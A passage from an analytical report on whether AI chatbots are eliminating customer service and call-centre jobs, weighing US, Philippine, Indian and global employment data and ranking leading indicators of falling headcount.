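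Like the gap in the count of representatives, this trend gap combines jobs that disappeared with growth that never came, and it would probably be smaller if the trend ended later. The fall of 700,000 is the firmer figure because it doesn't depend on any trend. But April 2023 followed an unusual hiring boom, and some employers may have been correcting for overhiring. If the institute counts customer service as white-collar work, representatives could make up a large share of the loss, since their number fell by about 263,000 between May 2023 and May 2025.

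In layoff announcements, employers attributed about 208,000 job cuts across all kinds of work to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman analysis described by Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. That is less than the two-year fall in customer service representative jobs alone. Companies could have cut jobs without naming AI, moved them abroad or left them empty when people quit.

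Goldman's Joseph Briggs has found that companies historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that holds for AI, data from years of economic growth will mainly show slower hiring, and the layoffs will come in the next recession. Telephone operators fit this pattern, since their number fell only after the Depression began. A recession also reduces demand for customer service directly, so it would be hard to tell which layoffs automation had caused.

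### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because the studies cover different periods. Humlum and Vestergaard studied the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, when most companies were giving chatbots to employees and few were letting them answer customers alone. The Stanford estimate for young workers grew between 2025 and 2026. A Danish study with records from 2026 might find a larger effect than the original did, although the American household survey already showed a steep fall in customer service jobs in 2024.

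Country probably matters less than it appears to. Dismissing workers is relatively easy in Denmark, so strict employment law is unlikely to explain its stable hours and earnings. Danish companies can't easily find Danish speakers in Manila, however, so Danish figures should include less offshoring than American ones. Some of the difference between the two countries may therefore be work that moved abroad, which would support the sceptics. However, the German trend gap suggests that large losses are possible in a European country where offshoring is also harder.

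Most of the remaining difference comes from method. The Danish researchers compared people who used a tool with people who didn't, while the Stanford researchers compared occupations that a tool could affect with those it couldn't. The Danish comparison gives stronger evidence about how AI assistance affects the people who use it. But an occupation can lose jobs through slower hiring even if every employee who uses AI keeps theirs. The Stanford comparison can detect those losses, though it also includes the effects of other forces that hit the same occupations at the same time, such as higher interest rates and offshoring.

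Testing deflection directly would require linking payroll records, including those of outsourcers' staff in other countries, to the number of contacts that still reached agents. Researchers could then tell whether an American job was automated, moved or never created, which they cannot do with the national counts or the payroll studies.

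## Call centre employment in the Philippines, India and worldwide

If American companies moved customer service jobs abroad, those jobs should appear in the employment figures of the countries that received them, mainly the Philippines and India. If bots replaced the workers, call centre employment worldwide should fall. The available data seem to conflict. Torsten Slok of Apollo points out that the Philippine industry has added workers every year for a decade, and concludes that AI is expanding it. Revelio Labs, which estimates employment from online professional profiles, finds that call centre employment worldwide has been shrinking since the end of 2023.

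### Slok's case that AI is creating call centre jobs

Slok's main evidence, as Rogelberg reports, is that Philippine call centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. Slok attributes this growth to the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper work leads companies to buy more of it.

But growth has slowed since generative AI arrived. The industry nearly doubled in nine years, growing by almost 8% a year on average, and it grew by only 4.4% in 2025. If AI were the reason companies bought more call centre work, growth should have sped up. Low wages are enough to explain the long expansion. Rogelberg puts the pay of Filipino agents at $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States, and dates the offshoring boom to the late 1990s.

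Slok's account also depends on customers asking for much more help. According to Revelio Labs, the chief executive of the outsourcer TaskUs has said that AI could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Clients would then have to buy between a third more support and twice as much to keep their spending the same. A May article by Apollo (2026) uses customer service as its example of the opposite outcome, in which a market shrinks because costs fall while the number of requests stays the same.

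Slok (2026) also relies on unemployment, which has fallen since 2021 from about 9% to 5% in the Philippines and from about 7% to 6% in India. The Philippine rate was high in 2021 because of the pandemic. AMRO, an organisation that monitors East Asian economies, reports that the outsourcing industry's 1.8 million workers made up 3.8% of Philippine employment in 2024. If a tenth of them lost their jobs and none found another, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. India's comparable industry has 1.65 million workers in a labour force of hundreds of millions.

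Most people who leave a call centre don't stay unemployed. Revelio Labs finds that half of those who change jobs in middle-income countries move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Automation could therefore eliminate many agents' jobs and lower their pay while the unemployment rate kept falling.

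### Which workers the Philippine figures cover

Slok's figure of 2 million appears to cover the whole outsourcing industry. Rogelberg credits it to the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), which also covers information technology firms. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, gives the association's total for 2025 as about 1.9 million.

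*AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP), until recently the Contact Center Association, counts 1.68 million full-time employees for the same year. That is 88% of the industry, but it still includes many people who never speak to a customer, since Context.ph's *AI boosts BPO productivity, talent shortage bites* lists accounting, human resources and online safety work among the sector's services.

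Using the smaller count barely changes the trend. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine BPO group says AI creates more jobs than it displaces*, CXAP's total rose 3.7% from 1.62 million in 2024.

Both associations represent employers, who have a reason to advertise growth to foreign clients, and their totals show little about changes inside the industry. Fortune (2025) reports that about 8% of companies in a survey IBPAP released in November 2024 had cut headcount, probably because they had automated some tasks. This share of companies doesn't show how many workers lost their jobs. According to Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, said in 2026 that companies had been able to redeploy entry-level workers affected by AI trials. Those workers would still be in the headcount.

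### How Philippine jobs can grow while the world total falls

Revelio Labs has 70 quarter-end readings of global call centre headcount since 2009. Headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

This is consistent with growth in the Philippines. For example, a company might employ 1,000 agents in Ohio and receive the same number of contacts every year.

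| What the company does | Jobs in Ohio | Jobs in Manila | Jobs worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the work of 300 agents to bots | −300 | 0 | −300 |
| Moves 500 jobs to Manila | −500 | +500 | 0 |
| Does both | −800 | +500 | −300 |

In the last row, Manila gains 500 jobs from a company that has automated 30% of its customer service. An economist who looked only at the Philippines would see an industry that AI had not harmed.

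The actual numbers are compatible with this. AMRO estimates that the Philippines has 16% to 18% of global employment in outsourced IT and business services. Suppose that the country had 17% of the world's call centre jobs in December 2023 and that the number of those jobs there has since grown by 10%. A 5.3% fall in call centre employment worldwide would then mean a fall of about 8% elsewhere.

AI may itself be helping work move between countries. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson found that eBay's automatic translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that something similar may now be happening with labour, because companies can hire across borders more easily when language matters less. AI would then be creating jobs in Manila by helping Filipino agents take work from people elsewhere. Slok's Jevons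 paradox requires the whole industry to grow, but Revelio Labs finds that it is shrinking.

Moving work abroad can't explain the global decline, though, since a job that moves stays in the world total. Revelio Labs also finds that call centre employment in middle-income countries used to rise and fall with other white-collar employment. Since the launch of ChatGPT, it has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment there has kept growing. An influx of work from rich countries should have increased call centre employment instead. Automation fits this pattern better, although customers' longer-running shift from the phone to websites and apps could also have contributed.

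### How far to trust online profiles

Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* explains that the company estimates the number of workers from profiles, weighting them to account for people without one. If a US engineer has a 90% chance of having a profile, each engineer's profile counts as about 1.1 people. The detailed occupational data come from the United States, and Revelio Labs extrapolates to other countries by assuming that occupation and country independently affect the chance of having a profile.

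That assumption could be wrong for call centres. Suppose American agents are half as likely as American accountants to have a profile. The method would apply the same ratio in Manila, where call centre work is a common first job for graduates and agents may be nearly as likely as accountants to have a profile. Revelio Labs would then count too many Filipino agents. It would count too few agents in countries where they rarely create profiles.

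Errors like these matter because call centre employment is growing in some countries and shrinking in others. In the calculation above, it grew by 10% in the Philippines and shrank by about 8% in the rest of the world. If the Philippine share of jobs were 30% instead of 17%, the same changes would reduce worldwide employment by only about 3%. Profiles may be a particularly poor guide to India. LinkedIn covers less than 40% of the country's workforce, according to *LinkedIn data*, a note on the OECD's AI policy site.

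The newest figures are the least certain. People update their profiles late, especially after a layoff, so Revelio Labs uses a model to predict the departures and new jobs they have yet to report. The steepest fall, in the latest quarter, therefore depends most on the model. Earlier falls depend on it less, and late updates alone are unlikely to explain eight consecutive falls. The comparison with other office jobs is more reliable still, because many errors in a country's profile data would affect both groups.

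### Slower growth and revenue per worker

If Philippine outsourcers were automating quickly, their revenue should grow faster than their workforce. The last column is calculated from the growth rates for the whole industry in Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*.

| Year | Employment | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +8.2% | +9.2% | +0.9% |
| 2025 | +4.4% | +5.0% | +0.6% |
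| 2026 (forecast) | +3.6% | +5.3% | +1.6% |

According to the article, the gap between revenue and employment widened in 2025, but its figures show a narrower gap than in 2023. Only the 2026 forecast has a wider one. The slowdown in hiring up to 2025 mostly reflects slower growth in sales.

Revenue per worker is a weak measure of automation. The figures are in current dollars, so with inflation at 3% a year, revenue per worker would have to rise by 3% a year to keep its value, and all of these increases are well below that. It can also rise because firms sell more expensive services, such as financial analysis. A weaker peso lets outsourcers charge less in dollars, which lowers revenue per worker without any change in how the work gets done.

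Revenue per worker also depends on the contract, even when the amount of automation is the same. Suppose an outsourcer earns $2.1 million a year from 100 agents, and a bot takes over a fifth of the work, leaving 80 agents. If the client pays per agent, revenue falls to $1.68 million and revenue per worker stays at $21,000. If the client pays a fixed price for each resolved contact, revenue per worker rises by 25%, to $26,250. If the client then negotiates that price down by a fifth, revenue per worker returns to $21,000.

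Nearshore Americas reports that clients are moving towards paying for outcomes. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, has described the same change, according to Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. A jump in revenue per worker could therefore come from either new contract terms or automation.

Rounding can also exaggerate growth in revenue per worker. CXAP says that this figure is rising by 5% in 2026, from $20,000 to $21,000. Outsource Accelerator reports CXAP's totals as $33.9 billion in revenue for 1.68 million workers in 2025 and a forecast $35.7 billion for 1.73 million in 2026. These work out to about $20,200 and $20,600 per worker, an increase of 2.3%. A better measure would be contacts per agent-hour, which does not depend on prices.

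### The lower target for 2028

In July 2026 IBPAP cut the 2028 targets it had set in 2022. The next table uses the totals from Cruz (2026), *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*.

| Year | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.90 million | $40.0 billion | $21,100 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.96 million | $42.3 billion | $21,600 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1.99 million | $45.3 billion | $22,800 |
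| 2028, downside | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |
| 2028, best case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target | 2.50 million | $59.0 billion | $23,600 |

The best case has 14% fewer workers and 14% less revenue than the 2022 target, so revenue per worker is the same. If the association had lowered its target mainly because it expected each worker to produce more, it would probably have cut workers by more than revenue. The new targets look more like a forecast of a smaller industry than the one targeted in 2022. AI could still be a reason for this, if clients replace outsourced agents with their own bots or demand lower prices.

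Madrid attributed the cut to AI, clients taking longer to decide on investments, and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Poland and Vietnam. Punongbayan adds that the original target had become unrealistic, since reaching it from 1.9 million would have required growth of 9.6% a year. The best case requires about 4%, close to the recent rate. Punongbayan concludes that the cut alone doesn't establish an AI shock.

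That is a fair reading of the best case, but the low end of the association's forecast range would leave the industry with fewer workers than in 2025. If the forecast for 2027 is right, employment would have to fall by 7% in a single year to reach that level. The midpoint of the range is just under 2 million, so the association's forecasts are consistent with almost no growth after 2027.

American politics could also slow hiring. Punongbayan points to the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Bill and to plans by the US Federal Communications Commission to bring call centre work back, which could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. A shortage of suitable workers may also slow hiring. CXAP told Context.ph that about 100,000 positions were unfilled, equal to 6% of its workforce, though CXAP wants more public training and so has a reason to emphasise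 shortages.

### Workers on floating status

Philippine headcounts can also include people who have no work. Under Article 301 of the Labor Code, quoted by the law firm Alburo Law, workers remain employed when their employer genuinely suspends business for up to six months. Workers call this "floating status". The employer must take them back without loss of seniority if they ask to return within a month of the business resuming. After six months the law may treat them as dismissed, and Manila Bulletin (2020) reports that the employer must then give them separation pay.

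Outsourcers use floating status when they lose a client. They assign each agent to one client's work, called an "account", and an agent whose account closes has to wait for another. In a case before the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the outsourcer Telus said it had put an employee on floating status because no account was available for him.

*Cebu BPO Workers Face Unpaid Floating Status After Quake, Typhoon*, by Robles, reports that more than 400 Wipro employees in Cebu faced up to six months on unpaid floating status in late 2025. Nearshore Americas reports that the company gave poor performance as the reason. It also reports an allegation that the American outsourcer TTEC put at least 1,500 agents on floating status, and that former employees blamed the loss of a Verizon contract. The figure of 1,500 seems to cover more than floating status, since Daily Guardian's *TTEC calls Philippine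 layoffs ‘need-based’ as workers push back* attributes it to BIEN, a workers' network, as an estimate of everyone affected by TTEC's layoffs. Neither case establishes that the work was automated.

Suppose an outsourcer loses a contract in September and puts 300 agents on floating status. If it reports everyone it still employs, its count at the end of December includes all 300, although the client stopped paying months earlier. It has until March to find them other work or dismiss them, so the headcount falls up to six months after the contract ends. News reports may not fill the gap, because Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, according to Nearshore Americas. Unions want a new law to close what they regard as a loophole.

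However, floating status is unlikely to explain the industry's reported growth. Even if all 1,900 people in these two cases were suspended at once, they would be about 0.1% of CXAP's count of 1.68 million. Floating status could account for all 60,000 jobs added in 2025 only if firms had 60,000 more people on it at the end of that year than at the end of 2024. It is unclear whether firms include suspended workers in the numbers they give the associations. The associations could settle this by publishing paid and unpaid staff separately.

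Agents can also be idle without being suspended. In a report that Hiru News republished, an outsourcing worker named Ponce described an AI assistant that resolves clients' issues before they reach a person, "leaving us with no tasks to work on". Such an agent still counts as fully employed in any headcount.

### India and Jamaica

Job growth slowed much more sharply in India than in the Philippines. *Artificial intelligence chatbots replacing India’s call-centre workers* (Reuters, in The Irish Times, 2025) cites figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital for business process management, which covers call centres, payroll and data handling. The industry added 177,000 workers in 2021–22 and 130,000 in 2022–23, then fewer than 17,000 in each of the next two years. Working back from the current total of 1.65 million, these figures imply growth of roughly 14%, then 9%, then 1% in both later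 years.

TeamLease's chief executive, Neeti Sharma, attributes the fall in hiring to automation and digitalisation. Generative AI was probably only part of the cause. Growth collapsed in 2023–24, when few companies let AI systems answer customers alone, and after two years of very fast hiring that some firms may have needed to correct. Indian outsourcers also compete with Philippine ones, which were still adding tens of thousands of workers a year.

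Direct evidence on how much Indian firms have automated is poor. Rohit Agarwal, co-founder of the staffing firm Zenius, told Nearshore Americas that "around 40%" of the country's call centre operations were automated. If he was right, the industry automated a large share of its operations without a fall in headcount. But Agarwal was guessing, and "operations" could include tasks such as checking the quality of calls, which never involved answering customers.

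Jamaica's outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years and now employs about 40,000 people, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). India and the Philippines have so far avoided such a collapse. Yoni Epstein, president of the industry's association, blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane can't explain losses before it struck in October 2025, and low productivity would give clients a reason to switch to bots or to another country. The 20,000 lost jobs equal a third of those that Philippine contact centres added in 2025. If some of Jamaica's clients moved to the Philippines, they contributed to the growth that Slok credits to AI.

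## Which indicators move before headcount

Indian outsourcers almost stopped expanding in 2023–24, but their total headcount did not fall. Anyone following recruitment would have noticed the change within about a year. It is still unclear whether the slowdown was a warning, because the industry has kept growing slowly since. Other indicators are just as hard to judge, because forecasters have only one or two downturns to test them against and companies don't publish the most informative ones.

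### Hiring and the people who leave

In any year, an employer's hires equal the number of people who left plus the change in headcount. An employer who needs fewer agents can therefore hire fewer people than leave, which avoids severance pay, tribunals and bad publicity.

Contact centres can do this easily because people don't stay long. In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which followed about 9,000 Americans born between 1980 and 1984, the median stint in a call centre job lasted less than a year. About 8% of the group held such a job at some point, though fewer than 2% did at any one time. Annual turnover can still be well below 100%, because the median is taken over stints, so ten people who pass through one desk count ten times as much as a colleague who stays throughout. *Customer Service Talent Market* (Heymans, 2026) puts turnover in customer service at 30% to 45% a year.

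The next table returns to the contact centre where contacts grow by 8% a year and machines take over another tenth of them each year. Each year, a fixed share of the agents employed at the start of the year leave.

| Year | Agents at year end | Hires if 45% leave each year | Hires if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 890 | 432 | 140 |
| 2 | 940 | 451 | 139 |
| 3 | 983 | 466 | 137 |
| 4 | 1,015 | 474 | 130 |
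| 5 | 1,030 | 472 | 117 |
| 6 | 1,021 | 455 | 94 |
| 7 | 975 | 413 | 56 |
| 8 | 868 | 332 | 0, with 10 layoffs |
| 9 | 648 | 171 | 0, with 133 layoffs |

With 45% turnover, the centre never lays anyone off. It loses a quarter of its agents in year 9 through departures alone, while still advertising for recruits. Hires peak in year 4, only a year before headcount, because most recruits replace leavers and the number of leavers rises as the workforce grows. With 60% turnover, hires and headcount would peak together. High turnover therefore delays layoffs, perhaps indefinitely, and makes a fall in total hiring a weaker early warning of falling headcount.

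Hiring can also fall when headcount doesn't. A centre with 1,000 agents and 45% turnover needs 450 recruits a year to stay the same size. If turnover drops to 35%, perhaps because other jobs have become harder to find, it needs only 350. Hiring has then fallen by 22% with no change in headcount or automation. A forecaster should therefore divide hires by leavers. In the table's first five years, this ratio stays above 1 but keeps falling towards it.

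The US government publishes hires and departures monthly in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, with a delay of about a month. The survey breaks them down by industry but not by occupation, so it can't isolate customer service representatives. Revelio Labs estimates both numbers from online profiles and job postings, as its *RPLS Methodology* explains. Those estimates are available quickly and cover occupations, but they are least reliable for the newest months.

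*Charts of the Week*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports the most striking hiring figure, a fall in customer support's share of new hires from 8.3% to 2.9% in about two years, with the sharpest drop in the third quarter of 2025. The firm cautions that this is a single survey. The figure also can't represent the whole country. If total hiring had been steady, employers would have been replacing only about a third of the support staff who left. At 45% turnover, that would shrink the workforce by 29% in a year, but the US count of representatives fell by only 4.8% in the year to May 2025. The sharpest drop also came after the national count had begun to fall, so this series confirmed the decline rather than predicting it.

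### Job postings and the 2025 rebound

Job postings are the fastest public indicator. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, publishes a daily index of advertised jobs, updated weekly. The index is a seasonally adjusted seven-day average, with 1 February 2020 set to 100. Indeed sorts jobs into sectors by title and has a separate series for customer service.

US customer service job listings fell and levelled off roughly a year before the number of full-time representatives did. According to *Inside the AI Revolution*, by the listings firm LinkUp, listings fell from nearly 150,000 in early 2022 to about 100,000, most steeply after ChatGPT's release that November, and have since stayed between 100,000 and 115,000. The household survey's count of full-time representatives fell by 10% in 2024 and hardly changed in 2025. No other public indicator has anticipated headcount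 as well for this occupation, though this is a single episode and the employer survey does not show the levelling off.

Part of the fall in customer service listings came from a wider slowdown in hiring. Total US listings dropped from a peak near 9 million to between 7 and 8 million as the 2022 hiring boom ended. A New York Fed analysis in Liberty Street Economics cancels out economy-wide slowdowns by comparing postings in AI-exposed occupations with postings in less exposed ones, relative to the quarter before ChatGPT's release. A forecaster could do the same by dividing the customer service index by the index for all jobs.

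That ratio has been rising. Human Cloud's *CX Talent Outpacing Broader Job Market...Why?* describes a spring 2026 Andreessen Horowitz chart, based on Indeed data, in which customer service postings were growing 10 percentage points faster than all postings. Heymans dates the crossover to August 2025. He and Human Cloud both conclude that automation has increased the need for people. Heymans runs a recruitment software company, so he has a reason to prefer that conclusion.

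The rebound in customer service postings is only about 6% or 7%. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that all US postings fell 3.7% over the year to June 2026, so growing 10 points faster than that means growing by about 6%. The index levels give a similar figure. The customer service index stood at 84.33 on 1 August 2025, according to *Customer Service Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a page that republishes the data. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* later put it at roughly 10% below the pre-pandemic level, and moving from 84 to about 90 is a rise of 7%. That leaves customer service well below all postings, which were 1% above their February 2020 level in June.

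Year-on-year growth is especially misleading after a deep fall. Fortune (2026) reports that Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, said demand was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI. Her example was software development, where postings rose 14% in the year to April 2026. In June, the index of software postings was still about 27% below its pre-pandemic level.

More postings might mean that companies want more agents, or that more agents are quitting because bots have left them only the unpleasant contacts. Postings can also rise without more hiring, so they may not predict growth in headcount. *Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff* (Sellers, 2026) reports that openings in finance and insurance, which employ many customer service staff, more than doubled in a year to 443,000. Hiring barely moved, and insurers' payrolls fell again in October.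 *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 162,000 of those openings appeared in October alone, while the national hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

We therefore don't yet know whether the rebound in customer service postings means the decline in jobs is ending. If postings lead headcount by about a year, the number of representatives should stop falling in 2026 or 2027. If it keeps falling at the recent pace, the rebound was a false signal.

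In *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) counted mentions of language models in news articles and on Reddit from mid-2022 to mid-2024 and sorted them by occupation. They found that bursts of discussion came one to seven months before changes in job postings, net hiring, length of tenure and time spent unemployed. Net hiring here means people starting in an occupation minus people leaving it, divided by everyone working in it.

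The strongest signals were in computing, the arts and education, not in the office work that includes customer service. The 13 occupational groups, four outcomes and seven possible delays make 364 combinations, and about 18 would pass an ordinary significance test by chance. Cao and colleagues reduce the risk of false positives by also testing predictions on data they had held back. But two years of monthly figures is a short record, and all of it comes from the arrival of one technology.

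### The age of the workforce

New customer service agents tend to be young, so an employer who stops recruiting soon has an older workforce. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries Dashboard tracks employment by age every month, using payroll records from about 25,000 American firms. The October 2026 update shows employment of customer service representatives falling in the two youngest groups, ages 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and growing in every older group.

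Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, taken together, has shrunk by 3.8% a year since late 2022, while employment across all ages in those occupations has grown by 1.1% a year. The growing total hides a decline among young workers that could give forecasters an early warning. The age mix of telephone operators shifted in the same way between 1930 and 1940, though total employment of operators was also falling by then.

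The cause is less clear. A hiring freeze makes a workforce older even if high interest rates caused it. With the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford researchers think other factors probably drove the earlier losses. Humlum and Vestergaard have since found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.

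Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, the number of older representatives in the payroll sample is still growing. Either the warning comes many years before headcount falls, or employers have settled on a more experienced workforce of about the same size. The sample can't show which, because it leaves out any outsourcer that went out of business.

The dashboard is still the best free tool for watching one occupation, provided that the user compares months within a single release, because the five-year sample moves forward every month and the firms in it change. The Hiring Lab changed the seasonal adjustment of Indeed's index in November 2024 and revised the history, so a forecaster who wants to know what the index would have shown in 2023 needs a copy saved at the time. Broader dashboards don't help, because a single occupation is too small to move the series they follow. Stanford's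 Transformation Tracker, for example, follows 12 economy-wide series such as productivity growth and capital's share of income.

### Measures that companies keep to themselves

Agent-hours per customer served would have fallen before teller employment did. The nearest public equivalent, tellers per urban branch, was falling long before the national total, though it could not be used to predict when the total would drop. Dividing by customers works better than dividing by contacts, because a free app can increase contacts without adding customers. The measure also falls when an organisation neglects its customers, so it should always be reported with the share of callers who gave up.

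Companies rarely publish agent-hours, and usually only because an auditor has asked. The best public example is the National Audit Office's 2024 figures for HMRC, which show that advisers' hours on calls fell by 18% between 2019–20 and 2023–24.

The automated share of contacts is more useful if it counts a contact as automated only when the problem was solved, and weights each contact by the time an agent would have needed. Suppose a bank receives 600 balance queries that used to take two minutes each and 400 disputes that used to take 12. Its bot resolves 540 of the queries and 40 of the disputes. The unweighted automated share is 58%, but the time-weighted share is 26% (1,560 of 6,000 minutes).

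If that figure rises while the number of customers is flat, headcount should fall soon afterwards. Nobody publishes it, but a company can calculate it from its own records. The old handle times go out of date, though, and some questions people ask a bot never had a handle time because no one would have phoned about them.

Average handle time for the contacts that still reach agents is easier to find but harder to interpret. It rose by about a third at HMRC over the same four years, but HMRC struggled to tell whether calls had become harder or advisers slower. AI that advises agents shortens handle time, so introducing it together with a bot could leave the average unchanged while both saved labour. Pay should be another indicator, since harder contacts should require better-paid agents. Yet Forrester finds that growth in US customer service salaries has stagnated since May 2025. Weak demand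 for agents may be offsetting the extra pay for skill.

Handle time could also help a company judge how close it is to a rapid fall in headcount. Automation saves more labour as bots reach longer contacts, so the company could check how long agents used to spend on the contacts its bot learned to handle this year.

### Outsourcers' contracts and revenue

Outsourced jobs can disappear before a company's own jobs do. Commonwealth Bank's contractor in South Africa reportedly shrank while the bank was hiring in Australia. Contract volumes should therefore be an early indicator. The contracts are private, but listed outsourcers report revenue, and sometimes staff numbers, within a month or two of each quarter or half-year. They also announce plans, and TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost reductions, according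 to Revelio Labs. The target doesn't specify how much of the savings would come from AI, so it can't show how many agents the software is meant to replace.

Andreessen Horowitz notes that the share prices of offshore call centre companies fell heavily well before those of software companies. Philippine employment still rose every year to 2025. Investors may have foreseen a fall in employment that is still to come, or they may have expected clients to pay less for the same number of agents.

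The price of a resolved contact would help distinguish between those explanations. If an outsourcer's revenue is flat and its price per resolved contact has halved, it is resolving twice as many contacts. Few outsourcers publish prices, so outsiders have to rely on revenue per worker. In the Philippines, revenue per worker barely rose in 2025 and did not foreshadow the industry association's cut to its 2028 targets the following July.

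### Estimating the hidden labour from outside

No one can calculate implied automated labour for American customer service as a whole, because nobody counts the contacts. The Social Security Administration publishes enough data to attempt a rough estimate for its phone line.

In fiscal 2025, about 4,500 available staff answered 33.1 million calls, or roughly 7,400 each. Automation had served 9% of callers the year before. At that share, staff would have had to handle 61.9 million of the 67.8 million callers served, which would have taken about 3,900 more people. However, the agency overcounted automated calls for part of the year. Using September's rate for the whole year lowers the estimate to about 2,000.

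Both numbers are based on the assumption that every extra automated caller would otherwise have needed an employee for a call of average length. The agency publishes no data that could test this assumption, so the table's ranges for those two inputs are guesses.

| Input | Low | High | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff if people had answered the calls | 2,000 | 3,900 | Yes, from call counts and staff numbers |
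| Share of those callers who would have needed staff | 25% | 75% | No |
| Length of their calls, compared with the average | 30% | 80% | No |
| Implied automated labour | 150 people | 2,300 people | |

The high estimate is about 16 times the low one. The published inputs account for a factor of two, and the rest comes from quantities the agency could measure but outsiders can't. Repeat calls from people the bot failed to help would lower both estimates. To narrow the range, the agency could send a small random group of callers straight to staff, record how many needed help and how long they took, and publish the result.

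### How the forecasts have done so far

Forrester's *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways* makes the boldest prediction, that AI will eliminate 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. This is a stronger claim than the version in which AI would "affect" almost half of roles. Forrester based its staffing models on assumed staffing ratios and containment rates, and recommends that managers test rising containment while holding the number of contacts steady.

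Those two choices greatly change how much a company has to automate to halve its agents. With steady contacts, it has to automate 49% of them if the bot takes them at random, but about 84% if the bot takes the shortest first and call lengths vary as much as they did at the Israeli bank. Growth in contacts of 5% a year over five years would raise the 84% to about 89%. In its other article, Forrester acknowledges that many contact centres will fall short of projected automation rates because of problems such as legal liability and poor links to older systems, and warns that estimates of job losses vary widely.

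The forecast is for 2030, but its pace can already be compared with others. The table assumes a smooth path from the 2.60 million representatives in the May 2025 employer survey.

| Path | Change per year | Representatives in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's 49% loss by 2030 | −12.6% | 1.98 million |
| The pace of the year to May 2025 | −4.8% | 2.35 million |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics projection to 2035 | −0.5% | 2.57 million |

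A slow start would not refute Forrester's forecast, since automating the easiest tasks first implies that job losses accelerate. The forecast may also refer to gross losses, some of which would be offset by new jobs such as supervising bots. In that case, no official count could show whether the forecast was right.

Two employment forecasts have already proved too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of representatives would fall by an average of about 15,000 a year from 2024, but its own series fell by 148,000 in the first year. The Philippine association's 2022 target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 is now out of reach even in the association's best case. Neither miss shows that automation was responsible, but a forecaster who assumed the official forecasts were too optimistic would have done well.

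According to ITPro, Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of companies will drop their plans for AI to take over support jobs. The partial reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are the kind of event Gartner describes, but the prediction can't be checked because there is no list of companies that had such plans. Heymans reports that 55% of customer service leaders have stable or growing headcounts while handling more contacts, but that figure doesn't show how many of them had planned to cut staff. The Zendesk executive's claim that AI would replace about 80% of people in digital channels within a year or two of 2025 can't be checked against official statistics, because they don't separate agents who answer chats from those who answer phones.

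Forecasting platforms, where people attach probabilities to questions and earn a score once the answer is known, would reject most of these predictions as too vague. A question about an occupational count would have a definite answer. However, the employer survey's estimate for May 2026 will share four of its six rounds of data with the estimate for May 2025, so much of a forecast of the 2026 count would be a guess about data the government already holds.

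### A ranking and three questions

The ranking below is for someone outside the companies. A manager with internal records should put the time-weighted automated share first.

| Rank | Indicator | Source and delay | Record before downturns | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hires divided by leavers | US government, by industry, about a month; Revelio Labs, by occupation | Hiring collapsed in India from 2023, but headcount has not fallen | Little lead over headcount where turnover is very high |
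| 2 | Job postings | Indeed, weekly | Fell about a year before US representatives did | Openings rise without hiring; rebounds from a low base |
| 3 | Age mix | Stanford, monthly | Young US representatives fell while older ones grew | Any hiring freeze looks the same |
| 4 | Agent-hours per customer served | Occasional audits, a year or more | Tellers per branch fell decades before the total | Gives no date; falls when service gets worse |
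| 5 | Time-weighted, resolved automated share | Unpublished | Unknown | Old handle times go out of date |
| 6 | Outsourcers' volumes and prices | Company reports, one to two months; prices mostly private | Commonwealth Bank's contractor shrank while the bank hired | A contract can move to another country |
| 7 | Handle time of remaining contacts | Occasional audits | Rose at HMRC as staff numbers fell | AI advice to agents hides it |
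| 8 | Revenue per worker | Industry associations, yearly | Barely moved before the Philippine target cut | Prices, inflation and exchange rates |

Three questions would help to tell growing demand from hidden automation:

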